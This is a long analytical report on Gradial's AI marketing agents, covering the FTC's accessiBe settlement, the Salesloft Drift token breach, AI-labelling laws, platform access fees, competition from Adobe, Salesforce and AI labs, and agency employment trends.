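The FTC has penalized a company for a similar claim. AccessiBe said its website plug-in, accessWidget, used AI to make any site comply with WCAG. The law firm Fredrikson quotes accessiBe advertising that offered compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year. The FTC alleged that the plug-in had in some cases failed to fix basic elements such as menus, headings, tables and images. It also accused accessiBe of presenting paid articles as independent reviews.

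The FTC announced a settlement with accessiBe in January 2025 and made it final on 21 April. The company paid $1 million without admitting or denying the allegations. It may no longer claim that its automated products can make any website comply, or keep it compliant as content changes, unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The order defines this as tests or other professional evidence that qualified people have gathered objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The FTC said each later violation could bring a penalty of up to $51,744.

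The order binds accessiBe, not Gradial. Gradial's agents edit a site's content directly, while accessiBe sold a plug-in for finished sites. Gradial's claim was also narrower, since it covered existing customers' results rather than any website. But the FTC Act requires every company to have a reasonable basis for its factual advertising claims. For Gradial's claim, the obvious way to establish one would be to have accessibility specialists audit a random sample of pages.

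Buying accessiBe's product did not protect its customers either. According to Fredrikson, scores of companies that used it were sued over inaccessible websites. In letters to public commenters on the case, the FTC said that a well-meaning website owner who relies on an ineffective product may also put off buying one that works.

### One service with keys to many systems

Gradial lists connections to several CMSs, email programs, ticketing systems and analytics services, so an attacker who broke into Gradial could try to reach many companies at once.

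That happened to another marketing supplier in August 2025. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, connected to its customers' Salesforce accounts through access tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without a password. Hackers stole these tokens and used them to copy large amounts of customer data. Google's account of the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce canceled the tokens on 20 August.

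The hackers had entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. They had not exploited a flaw in Salesforce's main product. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected. In its first report, Google linked the thefts only to Drift's Salesforce connection, but two days later it warned customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

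The Drift thieves copied data. Gradial's agents can publish content as well as read it, so someone with the agents' credentials might be able to put a false rate or a fraudulent link on a bank's real website. Visitors would have little reason to doubt it, because the address would be correct.

The best defense is to give the agents' account as few rights as possible in each connected program. An account that can edit only the savings pages can't damage the mortgage pages, whoever controls it. Gradial recommends such limits and also recommends giving each employee the lowest suitable role. But Gradial's *Roles & Permissions* warns that "There is no deny role", so if an employee has access through both a team and a direct invitation, an administrator has to remove both to end that access. These roles apply only inside Gradial. They would not stop a thief who used a stolen key to enter the CMS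 directly, so the customer has to set limits there too.

Logs help a company find out what happened. Larsen and colleagues found that the Drift thieves deleted some traces of their searches but left the logs intact. Gradial says it records each change, the rules the software applied, who started the job and what the reviewer decided. A thief who bypassed Gradial would appear only in the CMS's own log, so the customer should keep and monitor that log too.

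Gradial documents both staged publication, which gives people a chance to stop a bad change, and rollback, which lets them undo one that gets through. Rollback can restore the old savings page in minutes, but it can't recall an email, recover stolen data or resolve the complaint of a customer who opened an account because of the wrong rate.

Gradial's *Native enterprise security and control* also lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Gradial's *Security* adds yearly penetration tests, in which outside specialists try to break in. Both are valuable security checks, but neither tests whether the agents choose the right disclaimer. The security page also omits how often Gradial replaces the keys to its customers' systems, which any buyer who remembers Drift should ask about.

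### Labels on AI-generated content

As of December 2026, the United States has no general federal requirement to label advertising made with AI. But since June 2026, New York has required a conspicuous disclosure when an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-generated figure that looks like a real person but is not a recognizable individual. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. If the bank replaced the savings photograph in an advertisement with an AI-generated couple, it would probably need a label in New York, though it would not need one for an AI-written headline.

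California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, and puts its main duties on the developers of large AI systems rather than the advertisers that use them.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since 2 August 2026, companies that publish AI-generated images, audio or video that could pass for genuine records of real people, places or events have had to disclose that AI generated them. The same applies to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. That probably excludes most product copy, but it might include a health company's advice about vaccines. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. A health company that relied on this exemption would need to show that the review took place, and Gradial's record of approvals could help.

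## Can a company that links other companies' tools keep its place?

Gradial's agents do nearly all their work in programs that other companies own. Some of those companies now sell agents that do the same work, and the AI labs that supply Gradial's language models sell general agents that connect to the same programs. Gradial therefore needs customers to prefer a separate product that links their tools, and it needs the owners of those tools to keep giving it access.

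### Why one agent might span every tool

Suppose the bank launches a new savings account. The request is in Jira, the page is in Adobe Experience Manager, the email is in Salesforce Marketing Cloud and the legal approval is in ServiceNow. If the lawyer corrects the advertised rate, both the page and the email have to change. An Adobe agent could fix the page and a Salesforce agent could fix the email, but somebody would still have to check that both were done. Doug Tallmadge's argument for a single agent is strongest in cases like this. The Next Web says Gradial is betting that the real money is in the gaps between vendors' agents.

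A separate company can also be neutral. Adobe gains little from an agent that works equally well in Sitecore, and Anthropic gains little by sending an easy task to a cheaper Amazon model. Gradial can do both, and it tells marketers they can work across platforms "without being locked into any single ecosystem". Madrona says Gradial builds its governance and brand rules into the harness, above the models and tools. The bank could then write a disclaimer rule once, apply it to both pages and emails, and keep it after replacing its CMS.

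The connections are a weaker advantage than they used to be. Joining five programs directly to one another takes ten links, while joining each to a central agent takes five. But MCP lets a software company build one connection that many agents can use, so a rival agent can reach the same five programs without much custom work.

### Why the suites might do it better

Adobe and Salesforce reply that agents work best where a customer's data, permissions and publishing controls already are. In April, Adobe (2026) introduced an agent system, CX Enterprise, and said its agents reason over governed data and take actions that a customer can audit. An agent that sends emails, for example, must exclude people who have refused marketing. Adobe says its agent automatically inherits a company's consent rules and permissions. Gradial would have to get those rules and permissions from another system, and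 its standard contract forbids customers to upload some kinds of personal data.

Salesforce makes a similar argument about language models in *Claudeforce* (2026), which compares a model without a company's data to "a genius who's never seen your deals". A suite's agents also save some administration, because Adobe and Salesforce customers have already completed much of the security review and account setup that Gradial would require.

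This argument used to be weaker because a suite's agents worked only within the suite. That limit now holds only partly. Adobe began selling CX Enterprise Coworker, an agent that coordinates other agents, on 10 June 2026, a week before Gradial announced its Series C. Adobe (2026) says Coworker draws on Adobe and third-party applications and can plan a campaign, gather the audience and images, and launch it once people approve. According to the CX Today article *Adobe CX Enterprise Coworker*, this sets Adobe apart from Salesforce and Microsoft, whose agents work mainly within their own products.

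But Adobe's reach has limits. The new integrations that Adobe (2026) named in April are with applications from Acxiom, Demandbase, Genesys, RainFocus and SAP, none of which sells a rival to Adobe's CMS. Adobe's July contract terms (Adobe, 2026) also require a license for each Adobe product in which Coworker works. A bank that moved its website from Adobe to Sitecore could lose Coworker's help with the site but could keep using Gradial.

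Salesforce's Agentforce agents can reach outside systems too. MarTech's *Salesforce Agentforce* explains that MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration software, can turn a connection to another program into a tool for agents. Agentforce is also a much larger business than Gradial. Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play* puts Agentforce's annual recurring revenue at $1.2 billion, though that covers sales and customer service as well as marketing.

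Sitecore sells Agentic Studio, which Nicastro says has 20 agents for jobs from campaign planning to content migration. Moving a site into Sitecore means reading from another company's CMS, so at least some of these agents probably work with outside content. Martechvibe's *Sitecore Partners with Gradial* reports that Sitecore still made Gradial a strategic partner, to automate the steps between a marketing brief and a live campaign. That suggests Sitecore saw a gap in its own products, at least when it signed the deal.

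### Adobe as partner, host and rival

Gradial's relationship with Adobe began as a way to bring Adobe more business. Companies often hesitate to adopt Experience Manager because moving thousands of old pages into it takes months. In *Delivering AI powered Content Operations*, a post written with AWS, Gradial says its software can produce a mostly finished draft of a migrated page in minutes and cut the whole process from five weeks or more to less than one week. Adobe gave Gradial, AWS and the consultancy Slalom a session on such migrations at its 2025 conference. Adobe's description of the session, *Marketing at the Speed of Thought*, says AWS was moving thousands of pages into Experience Manager. Experience Manager is probably the CMS that AWS doesn't name in its account of the page assembly system.

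Adobe now offers its own version of Gradial's core service. Adobe's *Content Update Job* describes how this service would handle the savings page. An employee writes the page's address and the new rate in a Jira ticket, or attaches a marked-up PDF, then mentions Adobe's agent in a comment. The agent edits a separate copy of the page called a Launch, an Adobe feature that Gradial also uses. If the bank has loaded its brand policy, another Adobe agent checks the new wording against it. The first agent then posts links in the ticket so a person can review and publish the changes.

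The overlap goes well beyond small edits. Adobe's *Experience Production Agentic Capabilities* also includes bulk changes, such as replacing a product's old name on every page that uses it, and new pages built from a brief and a reference page. Adobe's agent can also import Figma designs, but as content fragments (reusable blocks of content) rather than full pages. Gradial may still handle patterns and nested components better on complicated sites, but neither company has published error rates that would allow a comparison.

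Gradial held its demonstrations in a restaurant during Adobe's April 2026 conference, where Adobe unveiled CX Enterprise. Gradial's *The new era of marketing execution is here* invited marketers to the restaurant for conversations "away from the show floor". Software companies often rent such places during conferences, so the choice doesn't indicate a dispute with Adobe. In its later summary of the event, Gradial still called its product a system of work "inside the Adobe ecosystem".

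Both companies also reach customers through Stagwell, an advertising group. Stagwell became Gradial's partner in November 2025, and in April Adobe named it as one of six agency groups standardizing on CX Enterprise. Stagwell can sell both, but it has less reason to recommend Gradial for a job that Adobe's agents already do. Adobe (2026) now describes itself much as Gradial does, as "the agentic infrastructure layer across models, platforms, agents and ecosystem".

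As the host, Adobe also decides which outside agents may use its MCP connection to Experience Manager. Adobe's *Using MCP with AEM as a Cloud Service* lists the applications permitted by default, including Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Amazon Quick. The makers or users of other applications have to ask Adobe for access. Gradial is not on the list, though it may connect in another way or have its own arrangement with Adobe. But AI labs that compete with Gradial have default access to a connection that Gradial may need permission to use.

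### What the AI labs sell

A large company may already pay for Claude or ChatGPT for thousands of employees. If those assistants can edit the website, the company may not want another agent just for marketing. Anthropic's *Adobe Experience Manager* describes a connector that lets Claude create, edit and publish pages when an employee with the right permissions asks. ChatGPT has a plugin that uses the same Adobe connection. Adobe also permits Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a developer could ask Codex to update a page.

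Anthropic sells several products for this kind of work. Claude Cowork carries out office tasks for employees, and Managed Agents is for developers who build their own agents. Plugins package instructions and connections for a particular job. Anthropic's sales team used Managed Agents to rebuild how it handles incoming inquiries, according to the company's post *How Anthropic's sales team rebuilt inbound*. A marketing department with good engineers could do something similar for web pages.

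Neither lab seems to have put marketing first. The product menu on Anthropic's *Netlify Enterprise* page, from November 2026, lists customer support, cybersecurity, legal and sales among the departments Claude serves, but not marketing. Other companies are supplying marketing tools instead. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, covers plugins for creating content and managing campaigns in its guide *Claude marketing plugins worth adding to your stack in 2026*. In April, Adobe began testing its Marketing Agent, which analyzes campaigns and audiences, inside both Claude Enterprise and ChatGPT Enterprise.

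The suites and the labs are also combining their products, which may be a greater threat to Gradial than either group alone. On 26 August 2026, Salesforce and Anthropic announced Salesforce in Claude, a plugin with 37 ready-made skills for salespeople (Salesforce, 2026). Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude* says sellers can use it to research companies, prepare for calls and draft updates to customer records. Claude does the reasoning, and Salesforce enforces the customer's business rules on every action. *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude* (Nuñez, 2026) reported that skills for other business functions would start to arrive in the third quarter.

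Adobe has gone in the same direction. The Agile Brand Guide's *Adobe Integrates Agentic CX Enterprise Coworker Into AI Platforms* (2026) repeats an announcement that Coworker is available in platforms from Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An employee can therefore start in Anthropic's Claude, use Adobe's agent for the web page and perhaps another company's connector for the email. This gives the employee something close to Gradial's single agent for the whole workflow without using Gradial.

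After connecting Claude to a CMS, the bank would still have to build a harness by writing the rules, choosing the tests, deciding who approves what and keeping the logs. Adobe advises people who change or delete content to use its assistant instead of calling the MCP tools directly, because Adobe's agents have built-in safeguards. It also warns that the same request can produce slightly different results from one time to the next.

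### Do better models make the harness less valuable?

Better models should erode some parts of Gradial's harness faster than others.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the best public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. That limit was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. A marketer at AWS needed at most about four hours to assemble a page, so length is no longer much of an obstacle. Software that breaks page assembly into small steps because the model would otherwise make mistakes on a long task should become less valuable.

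METR's figure is for tasks that models complete half the time. Most are software tasks, where a computer can check the answer. A bank needs a much higher success rate before it publishes an interest rate. Even a more capable model can't deduce which of two disclaimers the bank's lawyers approved last week. Someone has to store that fact, keep it current and give it to the model, so this part of the harness should keep its value longer.

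To illustrate the effect on Gradial's advantage with invented numbers, suppose a model alone gets 600 of 1,000 routine pages right, and the harness raises that to 900. A better model might get 950 right alone and 980 with the harness. The harness would then save 30 pages from error instead of 300, so customers should pay less for it. But the new model might also make whole campaigns possible, getting 300 of 1,000 right alone and 700 with the harness. Gradial could then make up the lost revenue from pages by charging for campaigns.

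This fits Gradial's move from websites into email and campaigns. Tallmadge told Anthropic that "the better the model's reasoning, the more complex the tasks we can automate". That is probably true, but it also applies to Adobe or any bank that connects Claude to its own tools. Better models expand what Gradial can sell without necessarily extending its lead, so it has to keep finding harder work where its harness makes a difference.

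### Buying from a competitor

Gradial's mix of models and clouds keeps it from depending completely on one supplier, but it would still suffer if Anthropic raised its prices everywhere or kept its best features for its own products.

Madrona compares Gradial with Cursor, a program for software developers that offers models from several labs. The comparison is less reassuring than Madrona intends, because Anthropic supplies models to companies like Cursor and also competes with them by selling its own coding agent, Claude Code. Although Gradial asks its customers to buy a specialized tool, it has bought general ones from Anthropic for its own departments. Its engineers use Claude Code, and its sales and marketing staff use Claude Cowork.

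A general agent may suit Gradial better than it would suit Gradial's customers, because a startup with about 100 people has fewer brand rules, approvals and old systems than Prudential. AI labs also have many other departments and industries to pursue, and connecting an unusual CMS at one insurer is slow work for a small market. Gradial is safest where the customer's systems are so complicated that neither a lab nor a suite vendor wants to connect them.

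### Who controls the connections

Companies that sell business software have a growing reason to limit outside agents. Many of them charge per user, and an agent with one account can do the work of many users. According to a copy of The Information's *Agent Toll Gates Software Companies Ponder How to Respond to AI Risks* (2026), shares in Salesforce, Snowflake and other software companies fell by 20 to 30 percent in early 2026 because investors feared this. Charging agents for access is one way to recover the lost revenue.

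Salesforce provided an early example when it restricted how other companies' applications could use data from Slack, its workplace chat program. The new terms took effect on 29 May 2025 for new applications and on 30 June for existing ones, according to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025). Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025), a Reuters story, said the applications that could no longer index or store Slack data long term included Glean, which searches across a company's programs. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) reads the terms as also forbidding bulk exports and the use of the data in large language models.

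Gradial accepts requests through Slack, but no public account shows whether the new terms affected it. The terms would matter more if Gradial wanted to copy years of a customer's Slack conversations to learn its habits than if it only read the requests employees send to the agent.

In April 2026, SAP, which makes software for finance and supply chains, went further and barred outside AI systems from planning or making calls to its software on their own, according to Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don’t*. PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* notes an exception for designs that SAP endorses, and says customers and partners objected immediately. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* advised customers not to sign any outside AI contract of three years or more that relies on SAP data unless they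 had a written exemption. Coverage of Gradial doesn't usually mention SAP, but a similar ban by Adobe would stop much of Gradial's work.

Fees have since reached programs that Gradial does use. In May 2026 ServiceNow, which is on Axios' list, announced Action Fabric, a layer that outside agents have to go through. UC Today's *Enterprise Software Giants Are Changing the Rules on AI Agent Access* says ServiceNow will bill customers for each operation. Bratton, in *ServiceNow Is Putting Up a New Tollgate for AI Agents*, reports that a JPMorgan analyst called the charge essentially a tax on outside agents. Bratton also names HubSpot, which makes marketing software, among the companies with plans to charge.

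In August, Salesforce promised to open its data and workflows to "any agent" through MCP and other connections. But by October, it was planning to make customers register outside agents, a step toward charging for each use, according to The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps*. The Information's *How Salesforce's Claude 'Tax' Backfired With Customers* reports that some customers' representatives asked why customers should pay both Anthropic and Salesforce.

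Salesforce now distinguishes two kinds of agents. According to LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026), published on 3 December, the more autonomous "enterprise" agents will use up paid credits when they work through Salesforce's MCP server. Gradial's agents, which run jobs in the background, seem to belong in that category, though Claude might not when an employee asks it to make a single change.

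The fees may be small at first. Constellation Research's *Salesforce revamps Agentforce pricing with Flex Credits* put the 2025 price of these credits at $500 per 100,000, or half a cent each. If one call to Salesforce's server used 20 credits and an agent made 50 calls to build and check an email, each email would cost $5. A bank that makes 2,000 emails a year would pay $10,000. The bank wouldn't choose or reject Gradial over that amount. But Gradial could do little if Salesforce raised the rate tenfold and the same emails cost the bank $100,000 a year.

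Fees don't automatically favor a suite's own agents, because Salesforce sells Agentforce through the same kind of credits and Adobe charges for Coworker by use. But a suite's owner could hurt Gradial by charging less for its own agents or giving them new features first. Anthropic has more bargaining power than Gradial because Salesforce wants Claude for its own products.

Large customers are Gradial's best protection. Adobe would risk angering AWS, T-Mobile and other valuable customers if it suddenly shut out an agent they rely on. A total ban therefore seems less likely than higher fees or slower access to new features. Customers can also ask for access rights when they renew their Adobe or Salesforce contracts, though Forrester argues that vendors are using the same period to rewrite terms in their own favor.

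### The cost of leaving Gradial

Gradial can make itself harder to replace by storing more of what its agents need to know. Over a year, a customer might correct hundreds of field classifications, write dozens of skills and build up a memory of past decisions. A new supplier would have to learn all this, and the customer would have to repeat the setup, which could again take months.

Suppose the bank pays Gradial $600,000 a year and a rival offers the same service for 20 percent less. Switching would save $120,000 a year. If the move costs $200,000 in staff time and disruption, the savings would cover that in 20 months, and the bank might switch. If the bank also keeps its pages in ACI, Gradial's cloud store, and the move costs $1 million, the savings would take more than eight years to cover it.

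Better models could make it easier for customers to leave Gradial, because a rival can use Claude to learn a new customer's rules just as Gradial does. Most of the original documents and example pages also remain in the customer's systems. The hardest things to move would be records of decisions that exist only in Gradial, such as why a reviewer rejected a headline. Before signing, a careful customer would ask for the right to export these records.

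Storing content also changes Gradial's relationship with the suites. As long as its agents only work in Experience Manager, they can make Adobe's product more attractive. If a customer keeps its pages in ACI instead, it may stop paying Adobe for a CMS. Adobe would then have a much stronger reason to restrict Gradial's access, and Gradial would find it harder to present itself as neutral. The Slack terms show another risk, which is that a platform owner can let agents read its data but forbid them to keep copies.

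### Rival startups and useful evidence

Startups compete with different parts of Gradial's business. Writer, Jasper and Typeface all sell AI tools to large companies' marketing departments, but they started by creating text or images rather than operating a CMS. AirOps and Profound help brands appear in AI answers. Nicastro also mentions Kontent.ai, whose CMS automates governance and translation, though a customer would have to move its content there first. None of these companies has published a comparison with Gradial using the same web pages.

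Suite vendors eventually buy some of the independent companies that link many tools. The Information's *Every Enterprise Software Firm Selling AI Products* reports that Workday agreed to pay $1.1 billion for Sana, whose software found information across applications and whose agents updated records. The deal was probably good for Sana's investors, but a customer that had chosen Sana for its independence would have lost that benefit. Gradial's investors could likewise do well even if Gradial doesn't stay independent.

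Public evidence doesn't yet settle who will control agents that work across tools, but several findings would help.

| Finding | Whose case it would strengthen |
|---|---|
| Customers with access to Adobe's agents keep renewing Gradial | Gradial's |
| Most of Gradial's jobs change content in two or more vendors' programs | Gradial's |
| Adobe's agents make as few errors as Gradial's on the same pages | The suites' |
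| Customers accept access fees and move work to the suites' own agents | The suites' |
| Companies get similar results with Claude or ChatGPT and a few connectors | The labs' |
| Each new model reduces the difference between work with and without a harness | The labs' |

A customer could test several of these at once by giving the same 100 web page requests to Gradial, to Adobe's agent and to Claude with Adobe's connector, then having reviewers grade the results without knowing which system made them. If Gradial also used Claude for its pages, any difference between its results and those from Claude with Adobe's connector would come mainly from the harness. Some requests should involve both a page and an email, because a test with only Experience Manager pages would leave out the work where Gradial's case is strongest.

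Gradial's best documented result, the page assembly at AWS, is limited evidence here because the work took place in one CMS, and Adobe now sells an agent for much the same job. The suites therefore have the stronger case for now at a company that keeps nearly everything in Adobe's programs. Gradial's case is stronger at a company that uses Adobe for its website, Salesforce for email and ServiceNow for approvals, but it has published no measured results for a campaign across such a mix. Renewals may provide the first useful evidence, since any customer that signed a one-year contract just before Coworker went on sale will have to choose again by June 2027.

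## Does the automation replace agencies and marketing staff?

Before a customer renews its contract, its finance department will probably ask what the company stopped paying for after it bought Gradial. The bank in the earlier examples used to pay its own employees or an agency to build its pages. Unless it now spends less on either, the agents are an extra expense, however many hours they save.

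Suppose the bank pays Gradial $600,000 a year. It could recover the money by cutting a $3 million agency contract by 20 percent, or by leaving five jobs vacant that each cost $120,000 in pay and benefits. If it does neither and uses the spare time to make more pages, it recovers the money only if those pages bring in enough new business to cover the fee. Gradial's customers have not published which budget they use to buy the software.

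### Fewer people or more work

In its June announcement, Gradial says marketing leaders have accepted that most of their teams' time and budget goes to "the machinery of getting work out the door", but it gives no data to support this. AWS says marketing teams spend "up to 80%" of their time on manual, repetitive tasks, but doesn't cite a survey. Gradial says work moves slowly through agencies, tickets and handoffs, and that agents replace "multi-week manual services". It warns that companies that keep their old systems will go on paying for them, partly in headcount.

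Gradial's customers emphasize added capacity rather than replacement. Nick Pappas of T-Mobile says the time saved lets the company "take on significantly more work at scale". Julia White of AWS told The Current that AI was freeing marketers from repetitive work, despite the "strong narrative around job replacement". For example, AWS's linguists often had to rewrite 80 percent of a machine translation to make it sound natural. An agent now corrects the grammar and adds local expressions before the linguists see it.

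Gradial and its customers' managers each have a reason to describe the change as they do. Presenting headcount as a cost the buyer can cut helps Gradial make a sale. A manager who needs employees to write down their rules for the agents would be unwise to tell them that the agents will take their jobs.

The two accounts can also both be true, because a company can do much more work and still need far fewer people. Suppose ten people make 2,000 pages a year, and agents cut the human work on each page by 80 percent. Two people could then make the same 2,000 pages, and four could make 4,000. The company would need all ten only if it made 10,000.

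Some companies might want that many pages. Anup Chamrajnagar of Gradial told AWS that a few companies write separate versions of their text for more than 500 types of customer. Few companies would pay people to write 500 versions of a page, so agents doing it would not replace anyone. But White doubts that marketing needs more material, saying "The world is short on great ideas and beautiful stories, not on content." If White is right, many companies will run out of useful pages to make long before their output grows fivefold. Staff would then spend the time saved on other work, as White says they do at AWS, or the company would need fewer people. AWS has not published how many people worked in its marketing department before and after the change.

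### The Stagwell partnership

Automation may affect agencies before it affects employees, because a company can let a contract expire without laying anyone off. Bain's *What Agency Consolidation Means for CMOs* says some marketers are already bringing creative production in-house, partly to save money and partly to control its pace and quality. Even so, several agencies and consultancies help sell Gradial.

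The largest of these deals is with Stagwell, which owns agencies such as 72andSunny and Code and Theory. Stagwell (2025) and Gradial announced on 25 November 2025 that they would sell together, run pilots with selected clients and develop methods that other companies could copy for using the agents. Stagwell would contribute design, creative work and strategy, and Gradial the agents. MediaPost's *Stagwell Partners With Agentic AI Firm Gradial* said it was unclear whether Stagwell was also buying a stake. Stagwell is not among the investors named in Gradial's two later funding rounds.

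Gradial gains introductions to companies that a startup would take years to win as clients. On its March 2026 earnings call, Stagwell (2026) put the average relationship with its 25 largest clients at $28 million. Stagwell gains a way to increase output. Its finance chief, Ryan Greene, said on the same call that AI in creative and production work was enabling "higher volumes of work without the proportional increases in headcount". Payroll was 61.9 percent of revenue in 2025, down 1.43 percentage points from 2023. If Stagwell measures that against its net revenue of about $2.4 billion, the drop is worth roughly $34 million a year. But Greene also credited tighter control of staffing, and the company was automating its accounting too, so the drop is weak evidence of Gradial's effect.

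Gradial's *Will the Real Agent(c)y Please Stand Up?* (2025) praises Stagwell for not "defending legacy delivery models". It says revenue lines and staffing models that reinforce the old way of working hold other companies back. That fairly describes an agency that bills by the hour.

Stagwell has since also become a competitor. In January 2026 it launched The Machine, which its chief executive, Mark Penn, compared to Windows for marketing. Storyboard18's *As rivals cut thousands, Stagwell hires top talent* had reported that the platform would connect with Adobe's systems, with promised cost savings of up to 15 percent. In March, the month Gradial launched its GEO agent, Stagwell introduced Search+, a product for visibility in AI answers. Everything-PR's *Stagwell AI* (2026) reports that by late October customers had signed contracts for $59 million of Stagwell's enterprise technology that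 year, more than double its original goal. A Stagwell salesperson may therefore have a reason to offer The Machine before Gradial.

### Why an agency would sell software that cuts its hours

Suppose an agency charges $150 an hour for staff who cost it $100 an hour, and a page takes them ten hours. The client pays $1,500 and the agency keeps $500. If AI agents cut the work to two hours and the agency still bills by the hour, it charges $300 and keeps $100, before paying for the software.

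An agency does better if it charges a fixed price per page. If it charges $900 and spends $200 on staff and $100 on software, it keeps $600 and the client saves 40 percent. If the client then orders twice as many pages, the agency's revenue rises by 20 percent while its staff work 60 percent fewer hours. The client and the agency's owners gain, but the agency's production staff may not.

Martin Sorrell, who runs the agency group S4 Capital, made a similar argument to analysts in May 2025. According to Digiday's *S4 Capital trades billable hours for outputs as AI redraws agency economics*, clients were asking whether a 20 percent saving in time meant a 20 percent cut in fees. Sorrell expected the price of each advertisement or other item to fall, but the number of items to grow fast enough to raise S4's total revenue. Digiday noted that this prediction served Sorrell's own interests.

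A year later, revenue had not risen. AdNews' *S4 Capital cuts 11% of workforce* (2026) reported that S4 had shrunk from about 7,000 employees to 6,200 and expected net revenue to fall slightly in 2026. S4's results show that cheaper production doesn't automatically bring in enough new orders. They don't disprove Sorrell's argument, though, because nearly half of S4's revenue comes from technology companies, and Sorrell said many of them were spending on AI capacity instead of marketing.

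Other pricing models are appearing. WPP, the British advertising group, won a contract with the carmaker JLR that pays it for outcomes, according to AdNews' *The AI knife shrinking advertising jobs*. Forrester's *The AI Cost Center Crisis* proposes a combined rate for an expert's time and the AI tools the expert uses. Neither model guarantees the agency in the example its $600. A rival with the same software could offer the page for $700, or the client could buy Gradial's software directly and drop the agency. An agency that expects this may still prefer to sell the software itself, since it would lose the billable hours either way.

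### Slalom and the AWS redesign

The consultancy Slalom has less to lose because it sells one-off projects. In the AWS migration mentioned earlier, Slalom used Gradial's software to move the old pages into a new site design, which saved "thousands of hours of manual effort", according to the conference description on Adobe's site. Gradial and its partners supplied that description, which doesn't include the number of pages or a baseline.

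Gradial's *Content migration* describes software that copies the text and images from the live site, so it needs no connection to the old CMS. The software then matches each part of the old page to a section of the new design, and a person can change the match. Gradial's *Announcing our partnership with Slalom!* (2024) lists strategy, design, technical setup and staff training as the work left for Slalom.

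Cheaper migration could bring Slalom more projects. If 3,000 pages took four hours each by hand, the job would need 12,000 hours, or nearly seven people for a year. At one hour each, it would need 3,000 hours, or fewer than two people. A client that wouldn't pay for 12,000 hours might pay for 3,000, which would give Slalom's staff work they wouldn't otherwise have. But Gradial promises that the finished site will take much less effort to update, which would mean less work for whoever maintains it.

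### What the job figures show

The best independent count comes from the IPA, the trade body for British advertising agencies. Its members employed 24,963 people on 1 September 2025, 6.8 percent fewer than a year before (IPA, 2026). Staff numbers fell 14.3 percent at creative and other non-media agencies but rose 2.4 percent at media agencies, which plan and buy advertising space. Creative agencies do more of the production work, so this difference is what one would expect if AI were replacing that work, but the census doesn't count production staff separately.

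Only 8 percent of the agencies said they had cut staff as a direct result of AI, while 24 percent expected to do so within a year. These figures don't measure how many jobs were lost. They may also miss agencies that need fewer page builders and don't replace those who leave, since an agency may not count that as a cut. Among departures for which the IPA had details, 58.5 percent were resignations and 14.3 percent were redundancies, and the number of vacancies fell by 41 percent.

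The Media Leader's *Agency employment declines 6.8% as creative roles hollowed out* reports only three other contractions of this kind since the 1980s, after two recessions and the pandemic. It says agencies could be "AI-washing" poor business results by blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The article also cites mergers, but Omnicom's purchase of its rival Interpublic (IPG) can't explain much of the fall in the census because the deal closed after the count.

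The merger matters more for the worldwide figures. Campaign Asia's *Omnicom and IPG jointly cut headcount by 8,200 in 2025* attributes 3,200 of the 8,200 job losses to IPG in the first nine months, after it had lost several big accounts. Campaign Asia's *Omnicom to axe and relocate more jobs* reports that Omnicom wants to save $1 billion a year in staff costs by 2028 through job cuts, outsourcing and moves to cheaper countries. Production jobs that move abroad drop out of one country's statistics even though people still do the work.

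Omnicom's revenue nevertheless grew 7.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, excluding acquisitions, according to Bizcommunity's *Omnicom Q3 2026 results reflect benefits of IPG acquisition* (2026). The agency with fixed prices would report rising revenue with fewer staff, but so could a merged company that closes duplicate offices.

WPP's trouble began with its clients. Fortune's *WPP’s sweeping restructure could save £500 million* (2026) describes a sharp fall in revenue and the loss of Coca-Cola's North American business and two Mars accounts. WPP's staff fell from 108,000 to 99,000 during 2025, according to AdNews' *‘Hundreds’ more jobs to go at WPP* (2026). Sostav's *Dentsu досрочно сократила 3,4 тысячи сотрудников и ухудшила прогноз* (2026) reports that the Japanese group Dentsu has cut 3,400 jobs and expects revenue to shrink by about 1 percent this year. Dentsu is also automating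 work, so shrinking revenue and automation probably both contributed to its job losses.

Demand for some agencies is still growing. Publicis, the French group, grew by 5 percent in the third quarter, according to MediaPost's *Publicis Grew 5% In Q3, Maintains Full-Year Outlook* (2026). Stagwell (2026) reported 8 percent growth in net revenue for the same quarter and 23 percent organic growth in digital transformation, the division that builds websites and connects marketing systems. Companies are evidently still paying outside firms for work similar to Gradial's.

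Brinsa (2026), in *Fact Brief*, compared Publicis, Omnicom, WPP, Dentsu and Havas and found no source that separates AI's effect on staffing from the effects of everything else the groups did. None of the five discloses how much of its AI savings goes to profit, new investment or lower fees. Brinsa's firm works with agency groups and used Claude to compile the comparison, but the reports above have the same gap.

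The job cuts forecast for agencies are larger than those made so far. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that agencies would cut 15 percent of their jobs in 2026, after an average of 8 percent in 2025. WPP had reportedly cut about 11,000 jobs since the start of 2025 and was preparing to cut another thousand (Ferri, 2026, *WPP prepara altri mille tagli*). About 9,000 of the 11,000 went in 2025, so this year's cuts, including the planned thousand, would come to roughly 3 percent of its workforce.

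### Entry-level work

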